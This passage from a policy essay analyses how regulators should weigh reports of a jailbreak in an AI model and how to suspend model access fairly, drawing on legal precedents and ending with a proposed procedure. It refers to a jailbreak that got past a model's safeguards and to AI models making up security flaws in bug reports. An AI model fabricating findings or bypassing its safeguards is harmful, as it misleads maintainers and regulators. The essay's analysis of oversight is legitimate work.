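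An official also can't simply borrow a rate from another field, such as the NRC's 19% for allegations about reactors. Rates can change quickly even within one channel. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have long invited outsiders to report security flaws. About 15% of the reports used to be right, but the share fell to 5% in 2025 as people submitted flaws that AI models had made up, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). By April 2026 it was back to around 16% (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, *Copilot or Culprit?*, 2026). An official who still used the 2025 rate then would have given such reports about a third of the weight they deserved.

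### Six callers, one finding

The same example shows why the number of reports can mislead. Before any report, the odds of a breach are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A competitor reports 60% of models that are in breach and 20% of those that are sound, so its report triples the odds. If six competitors test the model independently and all report it, their reports multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, to about 15 to 1, a probability of 94%.

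If only one competitor has tested the model and the other five are repeating what they heard, those five would have called whether or not the model was dangerous, so their calls don't change the odds. The probability is still 6%.

No public evidence shows that the other companies that called about Fable 5 had findings of their own, so their calls and Amazon's count as one report. A company that had repeated Amazon's test would have confirmed that the technique worked, but added little evidence about whether the results were dangerous.

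The same caution applies to Anthropic's supporters. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. They could speak from experience about how much cyber defenders need such models, but they had not seen Amazon's report and so could not assess its findings.

Press reports can also make one source look like several. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Axios both say that Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Each relies on an unnamed source close to the company, and the two sources may be the same person.

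An official can sort this out fairly quickly by asking each caller what it tested, when, and how it first heard of the problem.

### When to act before the facts are known

Even a weak report may justify an interim suspension if the danger is great enough. Let *p* be the probability that the model is in serious breach, *C* the cost of suspending a sound model and *H* the harm from leaving a dangerous one in service. Suspending the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the suspension is a mistake only if the model is sound. Leaving it in service has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Suspension is the better choice when

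*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%. In the example, a user's report would justify an interim suspension, but a competitor's report would justify one only after a test had confirmed it.

If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold falls to 1%. The base rate in the example is 2%, so the authority should suspend every model, including those that nobody has reported. A model that a user reported and the test then cleared would still exceed the threshold, at 2.4%.

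This is a problem for anyone who uses catastrophic risk to justify acting on a weak report. At a ratio of ninety-nine, which is easy to defend if a model might help someone kill thousands of people, the report makes no difference to the decision, and the same reasoning would justify taking the competitor's own model off the market. Officials could also justify almost any suspension by claiming a large enough harm, and outsiders would find the claim hard to dispute. Anthropic made a similar objection in June, saying that the government's standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

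A supporter of the precautionary principle may accept that conclusion. A suspension, unlike a death, can be reversed, and if 2% of models were in serious breach, it would be reasonable to keep every model off the market until it had been tested. Drug regulators already work this way. Precaution can also take costs into account. Under the best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

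I find this reply persuasive as an argument for testing every model before release.

In the example, an untested model has a 2% probability of being in breach, and passing the test lowers that to 0.2%, well under the 1% threshold. The reply is a much weaker argument for suspending one company's model because a rival called, while similar models stay on sale untested.

*H* should also include only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If attackers can get the same help from other public models, withdrawing one of them prevents very little. If *H* is then only a ninth of *C*, the threshold rises to 90%. This is why Anthropic's retest of Amazon's findings on other models mattered so much. A wrong suspension can also do more damage than it seems to, because defenders miss flaws they would have found with the model.

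A shorter suspension reduces both the losses from a mistake and the harm it can prevent, so it does not necessarily lower the threshold for suspending access. If losses build up evenly, a wrong suspension that ends after a day's testing causes an eighteenth of the losses of one that lasts 18 days. Harm may not build up evenly, though, since one attack on a hospital or a power grid could do most of the damage in an afternoon.

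### How to get better reports

Existing channels for reporting AI flaws often fail to collect what an official would need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how and where the reporter accessed it to fix a flaw, but most forms collect only the model's name. A report on Fable 5 without a version or date could describe a safeguard that Anthropic has already replaced.

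The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Their open-source form can send one report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. They consulted 49 experts on the design but have not yet measured whether it leads to more or better reports. They did not build it for filing reports with regulators.

**Disclosure of interest** would help an official decide whether to start from something like the 20% or the 6% in the example. A competitor should say whether it sells a rival model and whether that model fails the same test. Moussouris made such a disclosure when she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

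Knowing who the reporter is can also distort a decision. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,942 reports on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. When two reports were nearly identical, reviewers tended to favour the one from the person with the higher reputation. Officials may likewise give extra weight to a call from the head of Amazon. Disclosure is also hard to combine with anonymity, which only 3 of the 12 systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow, but an anonymous employee could still state their connection to the developer.

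**Reproducible evidence** has the best research behind it. Liu and colleagues analysed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source software projects. Reports that lacked steps for reproducing the fault had 17% lower odds of being confirmed. Where the reporter had used AI to reproduce the fault, the odds were 2.25 times as high, but using AI to write the report made no significant difference. These differences may arise partly because clear instructions make a fault easier to confirm, whether or not it is more likely to be real. The reports were also mostly about ordinary software bugs, which are easier to judge than an AI model's safeguards.

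Someone still has to run the evidence to check it. The projects' maintainers rejected 23.5% of the reproduction material that AI had generated, compared with 5.1% of the rest. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that inexperienced and malicious reporters can now produce text that looks professional, so good writing has become a poor guide to whether a report is valid. AI screening was also unreliable in 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 recognised only about 28% of the invalid reports in their test set.

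Comparison with rival models is central to the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners were drafting. The published draft runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

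This is a sensible way to judge whether withdrawing one model would help. But Anthropic drafted the scale after one of its models was withdrawn over a finding that Anthropic says other models could match. The scale also has a weakness as a basis for regulation. If every developer's safeguards fail in the same way, each can point to the others and score 0, even though the combined danger is large. An authority would then need to act on all the models together.

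**Independent replication** would have been practical in June. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers used code with flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Another laboratory could therefore have checked the results against known answers. The replicator should be someone neither side chose, which was not true of Moussouris. Longpre and colleagues describe a small precedent, a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Participants received a statement of what the model was meant to do and had to support their reports with statistically valid evidence. An independent panel settled disputes.

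US law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to federal officials about a matter within their authority. Penalties for knowing falsehood would not cover the more common problem of exaggeration. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complaining that many reporters twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability. Someone who does this may believe the exaggerated claim, and would be hard to convict even if they didn't.

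Penalties can also deter honest reporters. In the example, a penalty that halved competitors' false reports without reducing their correct ones would raise the value of a report from 6% to 11%. If it halved the correct reports too, the value would stay at 6% and competitors would report only 30% of breaches instead of 60%. There is little evidence on which is more likely. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models the cost of rules against spam but includes no low-quality reports, so it cannot show whether the rules deter them.

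Rewards attract more people to look for flaws, but may also attract more bad reports. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. The number of reports did not fall, and their quality later improved. AI models were getting better at finding real flaws in the same months, and Linux maintainers noticed a similar improvement, so the change at Curl may not mean that the money had attracted the wrong people. Curl also moved its reporting to another platform, then moved it back from 1 March, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about the effect of payment alone. A reward of a few thousand dollars would matter far less to a competitor than the customers it could gain from a rival's suspension.

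## A fair procedure for suspending or revoking access

A developer can often show quickly where a report is wrong, but only if it receives the report in time. The table below compares ten safeguards. Several of its examples come from outside AI because no government restriction on an AI company has yet included more than a few of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where a company or person had it | Where it was missing | What the lack caused |
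|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Love's driving licence: a third suspension in ten years meant revocation | Restoring Fable 5 | Anthropic's first fixes fell short of a standard nobody had published |
| Written notice of the facts | China Telecom | The Pentagon's designation | A mistake about Anthropic's control over Claude went uncorrected |
| Access to the evidence | Companies facing an EU fine | Greene's security clearance | He could not test what the witnesses had said |
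| Time to reply | China Telecom, which had months | Fable 5, where Anthropic's source describes a 90-minute deadline | Anthropic's detailed comparison with other models came after the shutdown |
| Impartial decider | Alpine, once a court required SEC review before expulsion | The Pentagon's designation | The official negotiating the contract also wrote the risk assessment |
| Measure no wider than the risk | The letter of 26 June, which let named organisations use Mythos 5 again | The order of 12 June | Americans lost models that the order allowed them to use |
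| Time limit on suspension | Montrym's driving licence: 90 days | The order of 12 June | Officials never had to justify the order afresh while talks stalled |
| Reasons | China Telecom | The order of 12 June | Anthropic had to guess which report or suspicion to answer |
| Path to reinstatement | The FRONTIER Act bill: each order would state the conditions for lifting it | The Pentagon's designation | The exclusion outlasted the government's main argument for it |
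| Appeal | The Pentagon's section 4713 exclusion | The delay of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI had no order to challenge |

Written notice of the facts is probably the most worthwhile of the ten for the effort it takes. The authority only has to send an email, and doing so can prevent a mistake like the Pentagon's.

Published criteria take the most preparation. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a major federal rule can take up to 90 days before publication and another 90 afterwards, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. The total can reach 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from both the review and the public comment period. Interim criteria that take effect at once but stay open for comment would be nearly as fast and would keep some outside scrutiny.

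Criteria also help an authority defend itself in court. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Supreme Court let her sue for unequal treatment. Mark and Scher doubt that an AI developer would win such a case, but advise regulators to document why they treated one company differently. An authority that suspends one model while a similar rival stays on sale would need that record.

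### When written submissions are enough

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications networks, gave China Telecom's American subsidiary most of these safeguards before revoking its authority to carry calls and data. In April 2020 several federal agencies recommended revocation on national security grounds. The FCC told the company to explain why the commission should not begin proceedings, and the company replied with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits. In December 2020 the FCC opened full proceedings and invited public comments, and the company submitted another 62 pages. The FCC revoked the authority in November 2021, 19 months after the recommendation.

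In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected China Telecom's argument that it should also have had access to more of the US government's evidence, a live hearing before a neutral adjudicator and a further chance to comply. The company did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it or that it could misroute American communications. It also admitted that it had failed to tell the US government about two applications, as it had to do under a 2007 letter of commitments that was a condition of its licence. A live hearing would have added little, because the company disputed only what followed from these facts and no witness's honesty was in question.

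The government also had classified evidence. The judges read it in private to check that it contained nothing in the company's favour, but they did not rely on it. Judges Katsas and Henderson both joined the ruling, though they would disagree about Anthropic four years later. Courts upheld similar revocations in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (D.C. Circuit, 2023) and, over a dissent, in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (Ninth Circuit, 2024).

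Not every disputed fact about Fable 5 needed a live hearing. Tests could show what the jailbreak unlocked and whether other models could do the same, and the two sides could have exchanged results in writing. But officials and people close to Anthropic remember the phone calls differently, so an adjudicator would have to question the people who took part to decide whether Amodei refused to fix the problem.

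Mark and Scher suggest another way to limit the burden of revocation: granting licences that expire unless the holder renews them. A developer would then have no indefinite entitlement. But officials could get rid of an unpopular company by not renewing its licence. Federal law partly prevents this, because if the holder applies for renewal in time, the existing licence stays in force until the agency decides.

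### Secret informants and classified evidence

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that made equipment for the US armed forces. The US Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) recounts that officials suspected him of Communist sympathies because of people he had known in the 1940s. An appeal board heard Greene and his witnesses in January 1952 and cleared him for secret work. In April 1953 the secretary of the Navy barred him from that work without another hearing. His employer had to dismiss him, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400 as a draftsman.

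Greene got a new hearing a year later. Officials confronted him with statements from people they did not name, including a supposed old friend who said that Greene had fallen under the influence of his first wife's "wild theories". Greene could not question these people, and the board members had not met them. The board normally read an investigator's summary and did not question the investigator.

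In Greene v. McElroy, Chief Justice Warren wrote that when official action seriously harms someone and depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. He thought this especially important for testimony, because a witness may have a poor memory or act out of malice or jealousy. But the Court did not decide whether the Constitution forbids secret informants. Greene won because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised their use. A developer could make the same argument if officials used secret evidence under a statute that doesn't mention it.

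Executive Order 10865, issued by President Eisenhower in 1960, lets officials use a confidential informant's statement against a worker. They must give the worker as full a summary as national security permits and take into account that the worker could not question the informant. When officials use such a statement, only the head of the department can decide against the worker, after personally reviewing the case. The European court in *Kadi* later took a similar view of evidence that the other side cannot answer.

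Courts developed further rules in terrorism cases. In October 1999 the State Department listed the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias of the People's Mojahedin, already on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. The D.C. Circuit (2001) held that the department should normally have notified both groups, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them reply at least in writing. It left the listings in place while the department corrected the procedure. In May 2003 the secretary of state decided to keep the Council on the list, according to the D.C. Circuit's *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*. In 2010 the court again ordered the department to let the People's Mojahedin see and rebut the unclassified evidence, as Courthouse News reported. The department removed the group in 2012. A right to reply gives less protection if the authority can ignore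 it for years while the listing stays in force.

*Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012) concerns classified evidence. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity and told it only one of three reasons. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this notice was inadequate and that the Treasury should have tried to make its use of classified evidence fairer, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity still lost because the court thought these faults had not changed the outcome.

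Both methods would work for a frontier model. The NSA could summarise a test by stating what the model did and how much it outperformed other models, without revealing how the agency ran the test. Anthropic had also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance before its dispute with the Pentagon, so it probably had staff who could have read the full result.

A summary may not be enough to protect a whistleblower. If only four people attended a meeting, a description of what someone said there will point to one of them. An authority can often avoid this by using the report only to decide where to look, as the NRC did at Millstone. If an employee reveals that managers ignored a failed test in May, inspectors can request all the test records from April to June. They can then use the record of the failed test as evidence, and the developer can respond to it without knowing who reported the failure.

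This won't work if the only evidence is what the employee heard. In that case, the deciding official should question the employee in private and give the account less weight. An account that nobody can check can justify inspecting the developer, but is poor grounds for revoking its licence. A competitor that makes a report has a much weaker claim to anonymity, because its identity affects how much weight the report deserves.

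### Acting before a hearing

Courts have long let governments act before holding a hearing in an emergency. Mark and Scher cite *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing. They expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous AI model, provided there is evidence of an impending emergency.

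Before suspending a model without hearing the developer, an official should have to show that serious harm is likely before the developer can reply and that the suspension would prevent it. A general reference to national security is not enough to establish either point. Warning the developer can also defeat the purpose of a measure, as a warning can with an asset freeze. For example, a developer that planned to publish a model's weights could publish them sooner. The authority could deal with this by forbidding publication for a few days while it heard the developer.

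The hearing must then follow soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York gave a racehorse trainer a 15-day suspension after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension, but state law set no deadline for a hearing and allowed up to 30 days after it for a decision. The trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it, and the Court held that this violated due process. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank officer because a grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge him with a crime.

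The authority can take longer to hold a hearing if an independent body has checked the report. No outside body had checked Amazon's report before the order against Fable 5, and the order lasted 18 days without a formal hearing. When an order rests on an unchecked report, a hearing should follow within days.

### Competitors and other interested judges

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the accusers and the judges were both competitors of the accused. Alabama's optometry board consisted entirely of optometrists with their own practices. The state optometric association, which admitted only such optometrists, filed charges with the board against optometrists employed by Lee Optical. Nearly half of Alabama's optometrists worked for companies, so board members could have gained many customers by revoking those optometrists' licences. The Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that this financial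 interest disqualified the board.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a competition case, involved a similar problem. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. Dentists complained to the board that other businesses were whitening teeth at lower prices, and few complaints mentioned harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling these businesses and others to stop. It would have needed a court order to force them, but they stopped anyway. The Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it, which North Carolina had not done.

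Neither ruling prevents a competitor from reporting a fault. Amazon reported on Fable 5, and Lutnick decided what to do. The danger would arise if an industry body, such as the one Hassabis proposes, let developers vote on a rival's model or run the decisive test. Its rules should exclude anyone who works for or has invested in a competitor and anyone with a large stake in the accused developer, which would rule out Amazon on both grounds.

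Government officials can have a conflict of interest too. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it is not automatically unfair for the same board to investigate a doctor and then decide the case. Emil Michael's position was worse because he was negotiating with the company he assessed. Timing also matters. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision by officials who had started with a preferred outcome but spent six weeks reconsidering it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the Northern District of California contrasted those six weeks with the single business day between Hegseth's announcement and Michael's assessment.

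### Customers who lose service

Customers have little constitutional protection when the government acts against their supplier. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public payments, and its patients wanted a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, since the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Under this precedent, Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have had trouble claiming a right to a hearing, though it could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export law.

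A good procedure should protect customers. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* gave China Telecom about two months to end its services. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days, and the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude. But users of Fable 5 had no warning and lost access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter.

An emergency suspension cannot wait two months, but it can leave some services running. If the dispute is about hacking, for example, a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes could keep its access. The authority could restrict only the dangerous function, or block new sign-ups while customers with verified identities continue. It should also hear from customers, because they know best how a shutdown would affect them.

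### A proposed procedure

The following procedure combines elements of these cases, and no legislature or court has adopted it. The suggested time limits run from when a report arrives and assume that the authority has testers on duty day and night.

1. In advance, the authority publishes its criteria for suspending and restoring a model, and each developer names an emergency contact.
2. Within 2 hours of a report, staff list each claim separately. They ask the reporter for the model's version, the steps to reproduce the fault, the source of the information and any interest in the outcome.
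3. Within 4 hours, they send the developer the claims in writing, with enough detail to repeat the test. They withhold the identity of any informant and summarise classified evidence.
4. Within 24 hours, testers whom neither side chose repeat the test on this model and several comparable ones. The developer gets the results at the same time as the authority.
5. The developer has 24 hours from receiving the claims to reply, and can offer a repair or a narrower restriction.
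6. Within 36 hours of the report, an official with no role in the investigation or in any contract with the developer decides whether to suspend. An order covers only the functions, users or places that the evidence concerns. It gives written reasons and the conditions for lifting it.
7. If serious harm is likely sooner and a suspension would prevent it, the official may suspend at once, with brief written reasons, for up to 72 hours. The other steps continue in the meantime.
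8. An independent adjudicator hears the developer within 72 hours of any suspension. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the adjudicator extends it, and can never exceed 45 days.
9. The developer can submit a repair at any time. Within two working days, the authority tests it and either restores access or explains what is still wrong.
10. Revocation requires a separate proceeding with 30 days' notice, two rounds of written submissions and a decision within 90 days. There is a live hearing if the result depends on a witness's honesty or memory. The authority must show that its facts are more likely true than not. Customers get 60 days to move unless that would be dangerous, and the developer can ask a court to postpone the revocation while it appeals.

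The 45-day limit comes from the FRONTIER Act bill, and the 60 days for customers is close to what the FCC allowed. The shorter limits are harder to justify from precedent, but testing a known jailbreak on a few models takes only hours.

### The same steps in June 2026

Axios' sources place Amazon's call on the night of Thursday 11 June, and the comparison below assumes 8 p.m.

| Time | What happened | What the proposed steps would require |
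|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | Amazon reported the jailbreak | The clock starts |
| Thursday, 10 p.m. | No list of claims is publicly known | Staff have asked Amazon for its prompts, the version it tested and whether its own Nova models fail too |
| Thursday, midnight | Officials had not told Anthropic that they saw a threat | Anthropic has the claims in writing |
| Friday morning | Other companies called, and officials met | Staff ask each caller what it tested, while testers run Amazon's prompts on several models |
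| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to its source | Anthropic is preparing its reply |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrived | Testing continues, with results due by 8 p.m. |
| Friday, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stopped answering | Anthropic has the results and two hours left to reply |
| Saturday, 8 a.m. | Both models were offline | The official decides and gives reasons |

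The decision would have come ten hours after Fable 5 actually went offline. If the results had matched Anthropic's later tests on weaker models, the official could have ordered a repair and left Fable 5 running. If the tests had shown that the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, the official could have used step 7 on Friday without waiting for the reply. Even then, passing all security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 might have been enough. Fable 5 now does this with blocked requests, but it is uncertain how quickly Anthropic could have set it up for all security requests.

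Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, so it gave no reason to suspend Mythos 5. The reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos would have been a separate claim. Officials could have told Anthropic which customer they suspected, or at least the period and type of use, without revealing how they knew. Anthropic could then have searched its records and closed the account.

### The objection that this is too slow

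Thirty-six hours may be far too long. A working jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of attackers in an evening, and leaked model weights can spread around the world in hours. Smith wrote in 2024 that speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. On this view, a careful hearing would establish who was right only after the damage was done.

Step 7 answers part of this objection, because it lets an official suspend a model within minutes if the evidence is strong enough. Early notice also saves time, because a developer that knows what to look for can often block a technique or close an account before an official has finished drafting an order. In June Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak but didn't know what solution officials would accept.

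Once a model's weights have been leaked or published, a hearing comes too late to prevent harm, but so does a suspension, because it doesn't affect copies that others already hold. Only security and testing before release can prevent that harm, so the risk from leaked or published weights is no reason to deny a hearing to a developer whose model runs on its own servers.

The emergency power carries the risk that officials will use it routinely. Under the 72-hour limit, an official who claimed urgency as loosely as Hegseth did would at least have to defend the claim before an adjudicator that same week. The authority should also publish how often it uses step 7 and how often the adjudicator disagrees.

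Some delay would remain, and occasionally it would allow harm that a faster order would have prevented, such as when an official waits for a reply during an attack. But officials who never wait will sometimes take a safe model away from the people defending against such attacks. The objection to delay is stronger for a full revocation on the FCC's timetable, since 19 months may be longer than a frontier model stays competitive. Step 10 therefore sets a 90-day limit.
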